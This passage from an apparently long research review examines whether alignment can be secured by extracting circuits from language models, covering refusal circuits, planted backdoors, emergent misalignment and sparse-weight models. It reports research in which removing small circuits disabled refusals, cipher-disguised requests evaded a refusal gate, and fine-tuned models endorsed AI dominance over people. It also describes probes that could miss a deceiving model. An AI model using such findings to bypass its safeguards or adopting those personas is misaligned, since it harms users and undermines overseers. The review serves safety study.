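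The theorem covers only whether a component belongs to the circuit. It doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful or complete, or that it behaves well on any input. If a discovery method always misses a backup head, the procedure will certify with high confidence that the head is outside the circuit. Separate work on verifier-based discovery does guarantee how a circuit behaves under small changes to its inputs, but so far only for small networks.

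### What completeness would require

The proposal's completeness condition is stricter than Wang and colleagues' criterion. Their $F$ is an average over prompts from 15 templates, and an average hides rare failures. If a circuit matched the model on 99% of prompts and had a logit difference of zero on the rest, $F$ would fall by only about 0.04 from 3.56. The condition for alignment by construction applies to each input separately. Writing $f(C; x)$ for the circuit's score on input $x$, it requires

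$$|f(C; x) - f(M; x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The test with subsets $K$ is still useful, since it exposes backups that might become active on inputs nobody tried. Even on a fixed set of prompts, however, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

The indirect-object circuit does not fully explain how GPT-2 Small behaves after a small change to the input. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that relies on detecting repetition should struggle if the correct name is repeated too. They added a sentence about Mary's good day between the sentence that introduces Mary and John and the one in which John hands over the milk. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John. The circuit helped them predict this failure, which is some evidence that their account of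 the circuit is right. But on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the original data, and Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the model's behaviour.

The certified circuits also suggest that more of a model matters as prompts vary. On indirect-object prompts unlike those used for discovery, the certified circuit needed 48.7% of GPT-2 Small's edges to reach its best accuracy, nearly four times as many as on familiar prompts.

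*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. It comes closer than most papers to finding a complete circuit, but that circuit is large. A circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. Closing the gap took 189 heads, and that circuit overshot, with a margin of 0.89 on one type of label compared with 0.55 for the intact model. So some of the heads left out had been reducing the margin. The paper describes the larger circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but no longer sparse.

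Each of these tasks has a right answer that a program can check and a template that can produce as many prompts as needed. A general behaviour such as honesty has neither, so even if researchers found a circuit for it, they could not yet measure how incomplete that circuit was.

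## Whether refusal, honesty and goals have circuits

Of the behaviours relevant to alignment, refusal is the easiest to score automatically. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and researchers have large public collections of harmful requests to use as prompts. Honesty is harder to score, broad character traits are harder still, and goals are the hardest. The evidence that each has its own mechanism weakens in the same order.

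### Refusal circuits in SafeSeek and SafeEvo

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuit that makes an aligned model refuse harmful requests. They learned masks over attention heads and MLP neurons, with two changes to the usual method. They rounded each mask value to 0 or 1 throughout training, not only at the end, so the circuit couldn't rely on partly active components. They also learned two masks together, one for a small circuit that should refuse by itself and one for a large remainder that should keep the model's other abilities. A penalty discouraged the masks from overlapping.

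To test whether the circuit was necessary, they removed it and measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised that share from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. The removed parts evidently matter far more to refusal than to general knowledge.

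*SafeSeek* tested sufficiency by running a small circuit without the rest of the model. The circuit had 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and it gave no harmful answers on either set of prompts. The paper describes a single safety circuit, but the set of components that passed the necessity test was a different one, with about ten times as many heads. So the experiments do not show that any one set of components is both necessary and sufficient.

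Giving no harmful answers is also an easy test, because a broken model passes it. Yu, Fu and colleagues saw this in a variant of their method, where the attack success rate fell to zero because the model had collapsed and could no longer do any arithmetic. They report no test of the isolated safety circuit on harmless requests, so the circuit may refuse everything.

They did run such a test for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They planted three kinds by fine-tuning. For a backdoor that made the model refuse whenever a certain phrase appeared, the isolated circuit responded every time the phrase appeared and almost never otherwise. Cutting 0.42% of the neurons out of the full Llama model reduced the backdoor's success on unfamiliar prompts from 100% to 0.4%. A backdoor with a vaguer trigger, text in the style of a poem, still worked 30.1% of the time after the cut. These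 results are better evidence for a compact circuit than the refusal results, but they concern narrow behaviours that the researchers had just trained into the model.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to language models before safety training, which already refuse some harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of the prompts in one test, while a circuit of 0.74% of its MLP neurons, running with all of the model's attention heads, refused 100%. This gap makes the circuit a poor match for the model by the standard of faithfulness. The search selected neurons that together produce refusals, without requiring them to refuse the same requests as the model. *SafeEvo* reports no results for the isolated circuit on harmless requests.

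As a useful control for its necessity test, the researchers removed an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| | Intact model | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1 | 88.1 | 35.2 |

For Llama and Mistral, the control supports the claim that these neurons are special, but for Qwen, random damage alone produced more than half of the increase. The comparison also uses only one random draw per model.

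Repeating the search on the same model gave circuits that shared only 26% of their components on average. Yu, Huang and colleagues conclude that models implement refusal redundantly. The search may instead be flexible enough to assemble a refusing circuit from many different parts, much as learned masks made some progress even on networks with reset weights. A circuit's neurons are still a good place to train refusal, even if refusal also happens elsewhere. When the researchers confined safety training to one circuit's neurons, Llama-3-8B answered 5.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 20.3% when they confined it to random neurons.

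### A gate and its amplifiers

Neither study explains how the components produce a refusal. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) partly explains this for Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Frank applied activation patching to single attention heads, using matched pairs of prompts in which only one prompt was on a sensitive subject. In each model, one head in the middle layers acts as a gate. It responds to sensitive content that earlier layers detected and writes a signal into the residual stream. Later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen that signal until it produces a refusal.

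The gate's measured effect is small. A normal answer is less probable after a sensitive prompt than after a harmless one, and replacing the gate's activation on the sensitive prompt with its activation on the harmless one closed 1.1% to 8.5% of that gap, depending on the model. Removing the gate weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. In Qwen, the gate ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, so a search that keeps only the largest contributors would discard it.

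Phi also kept refusing harmful requests when the gate was disabled, turning down 32 of 33. Disabling ten heads spread across several layers reduced this to 8. Human annotators scored these answers, so the evidence is stronger than the automatic counts in most of this research. A similar intervention on a group of heads in Gemma barely changed its refusals. Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads in all of them, but did not test whether later heads depend on those candidates. The gate-and-amplifier pattern therefore has good support in three fairly small models.

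Even a perfect extraction of the gate and its amplifiers would keep their weakness against disguised requests. When Frank disguised requests with a simple cipher, the detection signal fell by 66% to 88%, and the models mostly treated the text as a puzzle to decode. The disguised requests looked harmless at the gate's layer. In Phi, the signal rose again in deeper layers, too late for the gate to respond. This resembles the failure imagined earlier, in which a model decodes scrambled text only after its refusal check, though Frank does not claim that the deeper layers recover the request's meaning.

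### Refusing a request and caring about harm

A model may refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because the wording resembles requests it learned to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these apart. They examined three chat models at two points in the input: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the fixed template text that follows it. At each point they scored an activation $h$ by

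$$s(h) = \cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for that group of requests. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful group.

The models' errors help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model later accepted mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it later refused mostly scored as harmless. At the end of the template, the scores reversed, grouping requests by whether the model refused them. The models thus represented harmfulness first and refusal slightly later, in different directions. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1.

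Pushing activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". The harmfulness direction had therefore changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction had only made the model more inclined to refuse.

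A model can refuse a request without judging it harmful, as when it refuses to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room. It can also judge a request harmful and still comply. After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of compliance, the models accepted new harmful requests while their harmfulness scores stayed almost unchanged, so recognising harm is not the same as caring about it either.

A model that cared about harm would take expected harm into account in every kind of situation. In many of these there is nothing to refuse, such as when the model is summarising a safety report for a manager or choosing the next step in a long programming job. A refusal circuit produces one kind of output in response to one kind of input. Extracting it yields a safe behaviour but gives no grounds for inferring that the model cares about harm.

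Two circuit studies illustrate the difference. Frank's test cases included the censorship of Chinese political topics as well as harmful requests, so this type of mechanism can apparently enforce whichever policy a developer trains. In one experiment, *SafeEvo* confined training to the refusal circuit, which made Llama-3-8B refuse obvious cases without making it much better at judging harm. One version of the training cut the rate of harmful answers from 50.3% to 5.7% on plainly harmful requests, but only from 64.5% to 62.0% on harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones. A second version, which used pairs of better and worse answers, cut the rate on the disguised requests to 48.5%.

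### Honesty

Honesty requires a model to represent what is true and to base its assertions on that representation. The representation is the easier part to locate. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a direction for truth in models' activations. Steering along this direction could make a model treat false statements as true, and probes on activations separated true statements from false ones more reliably than the models' own answers did.

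This is good evidence that models have a locatable representation of truth, but a model would need one to lie as well as to be honest. An honesty circuit would also have to include the link between what the model represents and what it says. The closest evidence on such a link comes from a companion study that Frank describes, which compared how four models answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese. A probe distinguished sensitive questions from ordinary ones in all four models with at least 93.8% accuracy, yet 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers contained propaganda, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's were accurate. Changing the sensitivity direction altered the answers of three of the four models, but a direction from one model did not work in another. So researchers can influence something between detection and answer, and it differs between models. However, the probe only detected whether a question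 was sensitive, not whether the model knew the true answer.

Probes are also limited evidence of a mechanism. Naseem notes that an accurate probe may read information that the model never uses, and that lie detectors are less reliable when deception is sophisticated or when training has taught the model to evade them. Showing that honesty has a circuit would require a test like the one Wang and colleagues ran on name movers. Removing the proposed link between what the model represents as true and what it asserts would have to make it assert things it represents as false, while leaving its knowledge intact.

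Some evidence suggests that honesty is more like part of a model's general character than a separate module. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned more generally. It builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions increased a model's tendency towards "evil" behaviour. If honesty had its own circuit, one might expect damage to it to make the model dishonest but not otherwise misaligned. This inference is not conclusive, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model and may damage several circuits at once.

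### Character traits and emergent misalignment

Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and some answers endorsed AI dominance over people. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses a control experiment from that work, in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the vulnerable code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical, so the models must have been responding to the intent it implied.

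The effect replicates well. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, produced it in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built twelve training sets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks, and was typically strongest when the test task matched the training task. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any of the twelve sets brought the rate of misaligned answers back close to zero, even when the subject and task differed from those that had caused the misalignment.

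Such a broad change from such narrow data suggests a shared internal cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using sparse autoencoders to compare the features of four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning that misaligned them. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, while those for safety and the assistant's identity grew weaker. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model misaligned as many as 62% of its answers, and steering misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misaligned answers almost back to the original levels.

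*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the cause exists before fine-tuning begins. Four unrelated training domains all drew on the same small set of directions in the original model. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the following operation deletes them from an activation $h$:

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Removing a direction from an activation sets the component along that direction to zero, so removing the first axis turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from the weight gradient instead of the activations barely changed the rate, which was still 26.6%. Goodfire's attempt to remove pirate talk from the gradient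 also failed.

Persona vectors are a related tool, which *Knowingly Wrong* describes. Each is a direction $v$ for a trait, and

$$\langle v,\ \bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}\rangle$$

measures how far fine-tuning has moved the average activation along it. This shift correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows. The developers of persona vectors also suggest projecting training data onto them before fine-tuning, to catch data that would push the model in a bad direction.

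These results are impressive for monitoring and control, but they involve directions rather than circuits. A direction is a quantity in the residual stream that any later component can read, and it affects behavior through whatever else the model is doing, such as tutoring or giving financial advice. The proposal requires a part that can run by itself, and "good character" can't run without some activity for it to affect. Researchers could subtract a bad persona from a model or check a student model for it, but extracting a good persona would mean extracting most of what the model can do.

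The origin of these directions poses a further difficulty. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the harmful features, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. A model needs to represent villains to predict fiction well. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. A model can therefore represent villains harmlessly, but becomes misaligned when it learns to answer as one.

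Low misalignment rates after repair can also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data hid models' misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data. Askin and colleagues' easy repairs may be real, but an average over broad prompts can't rule out that some misalignment of this kind remains.

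### Goals

A goal would explain a model's choices across many situations, including what it does when its first approach fails. Changing a single persona feature alters behaviour in unrelated areas, which is one property a goal mechanism should have. This is probably the best current evidence that something like a goal could have a location inside a model.

Other findings suggest that these features fall short of being goals. Askin and colleagues found that the match between training task and test task made a considerable difference. A single new aim would probably affect tutoring about equally whether the model acquired it from bad tutoring or from bad critiques, so this result fits a learned manner of responding better than a single purpose. Their experiments also scored individual answers. A model that endorses AI dominance when asked about it has expressed an opinion, but it may have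 no tendency to plan for that outcome or work around obstacles to it.

The standard method of circuit discovery is also hard to apply to goals, because its results depend on the choice of prompts. Suppose a model aims either to help its users or to win their approval. On most prompts both aims lead to the same answer, so a circuit found with those prompts could serve either one and would be equally faithful in both cases. Researchers would need prompts on which the two aims lead to different answers, and some way to know what those answers are. Grammar determines the right answer when the task is to identify an indirect object, but researchers studying a goal that a model might have acquired in training would have to guess the alternatives before they could test for them.

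A model may also have a goal that isn't located in a compact circuit. Charbel Raphael's argument that deception could be diffuse applies at least as well to goals, which might consist of many small preferences spread over a model's layers. None of the studies above rules this out, so failing to find a goal circuit would not show that a model lacks goals.

### The case for narrow tools

Someone who wants a limited product can reasonably reply that the model's motives don't matter. For example, a pharmacy might use a small model to answer questions about drug interactions and pass everything else to a pharmacist. The model couldn't send messages, run code or remember earlier conversations. If it answered correctly and refused what it should, its lack of concern for patients would harm nobody. A refusal circuit, or something with the same function, might be all the alignment this product needs.

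Zhao and colleagues built something close to such a component. Their Latent Guard blocks a request when the model's own harmfulness score is positive, regardless of what the model was about to answer. With Qwen2, it caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe requests, caught 17.8%. For requests hidden inside elaborate prompt templates, Latent Guard caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. On ordinary harmful requests that the three models had wrongly accepted, Latent Guard's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 93.9%. Latent Guard reads activations from the whole model, so it isn't an extracted circuit, but it does suggest that anyone building a narrow tool should try to extract the judgement of harm before the habit of refusing.

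The argument for narrow tools works as long as harm comes from a request that the tool can recognise and decline. It is strong when the pharmacy's model only answers questions. It is much weaker if the pharmacy also lets the model order stock and adjust prescriptions, because a series of individually acceptable steps could then cause harm without any single request to refuse.

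## Running a circuit as a model of its own

A narrow tool needs a circuit that keeps working after the rest of the model is removed. The discovery methods described earlier do not produce one, because they keep the whole model in memory and overwrite signals as it runs, which slows it down. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025) report in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that deleting everything outside a known circuit in one step has disastrous results. They instead delete components one at a time and check the model before making each deletion permanent.

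### Deleting components from GPT-2 Small

The researcher supplies two sets of prompts for the task, one for computing average activations and one for checking the results. The procedure works from the last layer to the first, testing each attention head and, optionally, each MLP layer. It ablates the component and permanently deletes it if the ablation raises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, the same test that ACDC applies to edges. Removing whole components instead of edges gives a less precise circuit but a smaller and faster model.

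They also need deletion to have the same effect as ablation. For zero ablation this is automatic, since every component adds its output to the residual stream, and adding zero is the same as adding nothing. Mean ablation takes one more step. An attention layer with heads $h_1, h_2, \dots$ updates the stream $x_i$ to

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{k} h_k(x_i)$$

Replacing head $j$'s output with its average $\bar h_j$ gives

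$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \bar h_j + \sum_{k \neq j} h_k(x_i)$$

The average does not depend on the current prompt, so it is a constant bias of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. It replaces a head with 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, or an MLP layer with about 4.7 million.

The bias makes a large difference. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the method on completing three-letter acronyms, where the model has to supply the "O" of "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they removed more than about 20% of the parameters. With mean ablation, the model was still perfectly accurate on the validation prompts with only two of its 144 heads, as long as it kept all its MLP layers.

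The table gives their averages over five runs with mean ablation, including results for the two GPT-2 Small tasks described earlier. The last column shows what share of the heads in earlier, hand-identified circuits survived.

| Task | Deleted | Parameters removed | Accuracy | Known heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | Heads only | 32.88% | 99.92% | 20.00% |
| Acronyms | Heads and MLP layers | 63.70% | 78.64% | 40.00% |
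| Indirect objects | Heads only | 28.66% | 100.00% | 57.40% |
| Indirect objects | Heads and MLP layers | 72.31% | 96.53% | 35.65% |
| Greater-Than | Heads only | 32.65% | 100.00% | 37.50% |
| Greater-Than | Heads and MLP layers | 82.77% | 99.84% | 25.00% |

These percentages exclude the embedding tables, which hold about 39 million of GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters. If they are included, the smallest Greater-Than model is about 43% of the size of the original.

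Most of the hand-identified heads are missing from the extracted models. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of these heads contribute very little and that a constant can adequately replace others. The procedure probably also removes backup heads, including any that matter only on unusual prompts.

García-Carrasco and colleagues also trained students of similar size to match GPT-2 Small's logits on the same prompts. These students did far worse on two of the tasks, with at most 13% accuracy on acronyms and 3% on indirect objects, although they reached 78% and 93% on Greater-Than. The researchers attribute this to the amount of data. The students started from scratch with only 150 to 250 prompts per batch, whereas the extracted models already had weights that could do the task. The comparison is good evidence that extraction needs little data, but it doesn't show how well a student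 would do with plenty of data.

The study covers one small model and fixed-length prompts with one-token answers. It also measures accuracy only on the tasks for which the researchers extracted the models, so the results don't show how an extracted model behaves on other text.

### Training models that come apart cleanly

Whole heads and MLP layers are crude units for extraction, since superposition packs many computations into each of them. In *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training small transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. The permitted fraction of nonzero weights shrank during training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which are single entries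 in the residual stream, so training tends to keep a concept in one place.

Other methods make activations sparse instead. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that constraining the weights is a simple way to ensure that few parts interact. It leaves no "interference weights", the stray connections between unrelated features that superposition produces.

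The team wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and learned a mask for each task. Each node in the resulting circuits is as small as possible: a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The team held discarded nodes at their average value over the training data and searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, at which the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%. Sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on Python code.

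The quote-closing circuit from the start of this report has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow by arithmetic. Its attention head computes

$$o = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q k_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q k_s)}$$

where $t$ and $s$ run over the tokens so far. The neuron that detects quotation marks supplies the key $k_t$, which is high at an opening mark of either type. The neuron that separates the types supplies the value $v_t$, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The query $q$ is a positive constant. To take invented numbers, suppose that $q k_t$ is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of 148.4/157.4, or about 0.94. If its value is +1 or −1 and the other values are 0, the output is +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark closes the string.

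Gao and colleagues also checked the constant query outside the task. Fixing the query at one value across all the training data raised the loss less than a fifth as much as deleting the head's output did.

A second circuit closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. An attention head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over the context and averages a signal that is active at opening brackets. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, its output is proportional to $b/n$. A head in layer 4 signals a nested list when this output exceeds a threshold.

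Because of this averaging, a threshold that works on short lists will fail on long ones. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. The failure occurred in the complete model as well as in the pruned circuit, and even in dense models of similar ability. They also predicted the opposite error, and when they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

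Knowing the mechanism exposed failures that tests on short lists would have missed, which is good evidence for the weak sense of "aligned by construction". But extracting the circuit would not have fixed those failures, because a faithful copy would have the same weakness.

These circuits were among the easiest to read. Gao and colleagues interpreted three, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The quote closer's four main parts have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket counter is much more entangled, and its parts have 1,500 edges to the rest of the model in total. The researchers merged some of its redundant parts by hand and left 59 attention channels and neurons out of their simplified account.

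### Whether pruning finds the model's own mechanism

A small circuit that does the task may still work differently from the model it came from. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a strict test that replaces the values of nodes that supposedly don't matter with values they take on other training text, then checks whether the result changes. Holding those nodes at their average is a much easier test to pass.

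In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) investigated this gap by training two-layer sparse models on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, so the main finding mostly held up. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the word after "when rita went to the woods," should be "when", or "is" if the name is a man's. This rule had no use in the original model. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, in which the next word is "she" or "he".

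Pruning can evidently assemble a new mechanism from parts that did something else in the original model. In one circuit, a node that had responded to male names responded to female names after pruning. In another, an attention head that had focused on the name attended equally to every token after pruning. The head still worked because the circuit had kept only values that were large at names.

Drori's most important test for extraction used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pruning data always paired people of opposite genders, so the pronoun could equally well follow either of two rules, matching the gender of the first person named or being the opposite of the second's. The original model followed the first rule, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different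 random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits met the target loss. Many of these followed the second rule, so they gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

One cause may be the normalisation step before the model's output, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. A pruned circuit writes much less to the stream than the full model does, and normalisation amplifies what remains. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another.

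Drori considers these results a criticism of the pruning method, with little bearing on sparse training. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. One reader of the post suggested a stricter pruning method, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running, so the kept nodes have to work whatever the adversary chooses.

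An extracted circuit can be useful even if it uses a different mechanism from the original model, but what researchers learned about its parts in the original model may then no longer be true. They would need to study the circuit again after extracting it, and test it on inputs where the rules it might be following give different answers.

### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse training produces a new model, but most people want to extract circuits from models they already have. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with "bridges", one before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which translates the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into sparse ones, and a decoder $g_i$, which translates the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$ back.

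Training makes the translations accurate and also makes mixed runs work. Write $S_i$ for the part of the sparse model from layer $i$ to the output, $D_i$ for the same part of the dense model, and $y^d$ for the dense model's own output. Two of the loss terms are

$$\sum_i D_{KL}\big(y^d \,\|\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i D_{KL}\big(y^d \,\|\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

In the first, a run starts in the dense model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the sparse one. In the second, it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Both should produce the same predictions as the dense model.

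Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on four-layer models by changing a meaningful channel in the sparse model and applying the corresponding change to the dense model. Changing the channel for quote type sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. A similar change made the dense model treat "return True" more like "while True", which a colon should follow, but the effect was weaker. These results suggest that the two models represent some features in corresponding ways. The bridged sparse model is still a separate network trained to imitate the dense one, so extracting a circuit from it does not extract one from the dense model.

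The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Better software could close part of this gap, but current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. The researchers have also been unable to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they regard fully interpreting a frontier model this way as infeasible. They propose bridging only a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, noted that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

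### Single weights and factored matrices

All these circuits depend on a chosen task, so they don't show what a part does outside that task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of single weights that hold across all of a model's training text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to predict those places, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

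To score a function, they compared four versions of the model: with the weight intact, with it removed everywhere, with it restored only where the function predicted that it matters, and with it restored only elsewhere. If the losses of these versions are $L_0$, $L_\varnothing$, $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

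A good function has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight at the predicted places lowers the loss to 2.001, and restoring it elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.009, recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and rejected any function that applied to more than half of the text.

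On fresh text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, as did 9.6% of those from Drori's. In two dense models, only 1.5% and 0.4% did. Among weights with large effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. Sparse training evidently makes single weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still have no adequate description.

The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also drew their fresh text from the same kind of source as the original, and left other kinds of input for later work. Someone who wants to know what a retained weight will do in unfamiliar situations would need tests on those other inputs.

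A second follow-up tackles the cost of sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take an existing dense model and approximate each weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. For an input activation $h$,

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h A_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}$$

Each term is a separate unit. Unit $i$ reads a few entries of $h$ through column $i$ of $A$, combines them into one number, and writes that number to a few outputs through row $i$ of $B$. Researchers can ablate units in the usual way. A unit held at its average $\mu_i$ contributes the fixed vector $\mu_i B_{i,:}$, so here too they could delete the unit and add that vector as a bias.

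Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. When they replaced all 48, small errors accumulated from layer to layer and the loss reached 3.90. Retraining only the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but used 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 21 million for the decomposition. The decomposed model's circuits were about as good as the sparse model's on two tasks. On the other two, one of which involved indirect objects, removing the circuits harmed the decomposed model's performance but did little or no harm to the sparse model's.

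The saving is impressive, but about 32% of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also measured each circuit against the decomposed model it came from, so a good score does not guarantee the original dense model works the same way. They warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

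*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a different approach, in which the company Guide Labs built its language model Steerling-8B with a concept layer between an ordinary stack of transformer layers and the output. Guide Labs first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. During training, the concept layer learned to represent each activation as a sum of labelled concepts, "unknown" concepts that the model learned without labels, and a residual for everything else.

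In simplified form, the score for an output token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \Big(\sum_i c_i e_i + \sum_j u_j e'_j + r\Big)\cdot W_y$$

where $c_i$ is how active labelled concept $i$ is, $e_i$ is its direction, $u_j$ and $e'_j$ are the same for an unknown concept, $r$ is the residual, and $W_y$ holds the output weights for that token. Because the score is a sum, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to it, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining.

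Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also reports that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models get larger, and that the company's measures of interpretability improve with size. If independent tests confirm these results, the approach is far more practical than weight sparsity for a model of this size.

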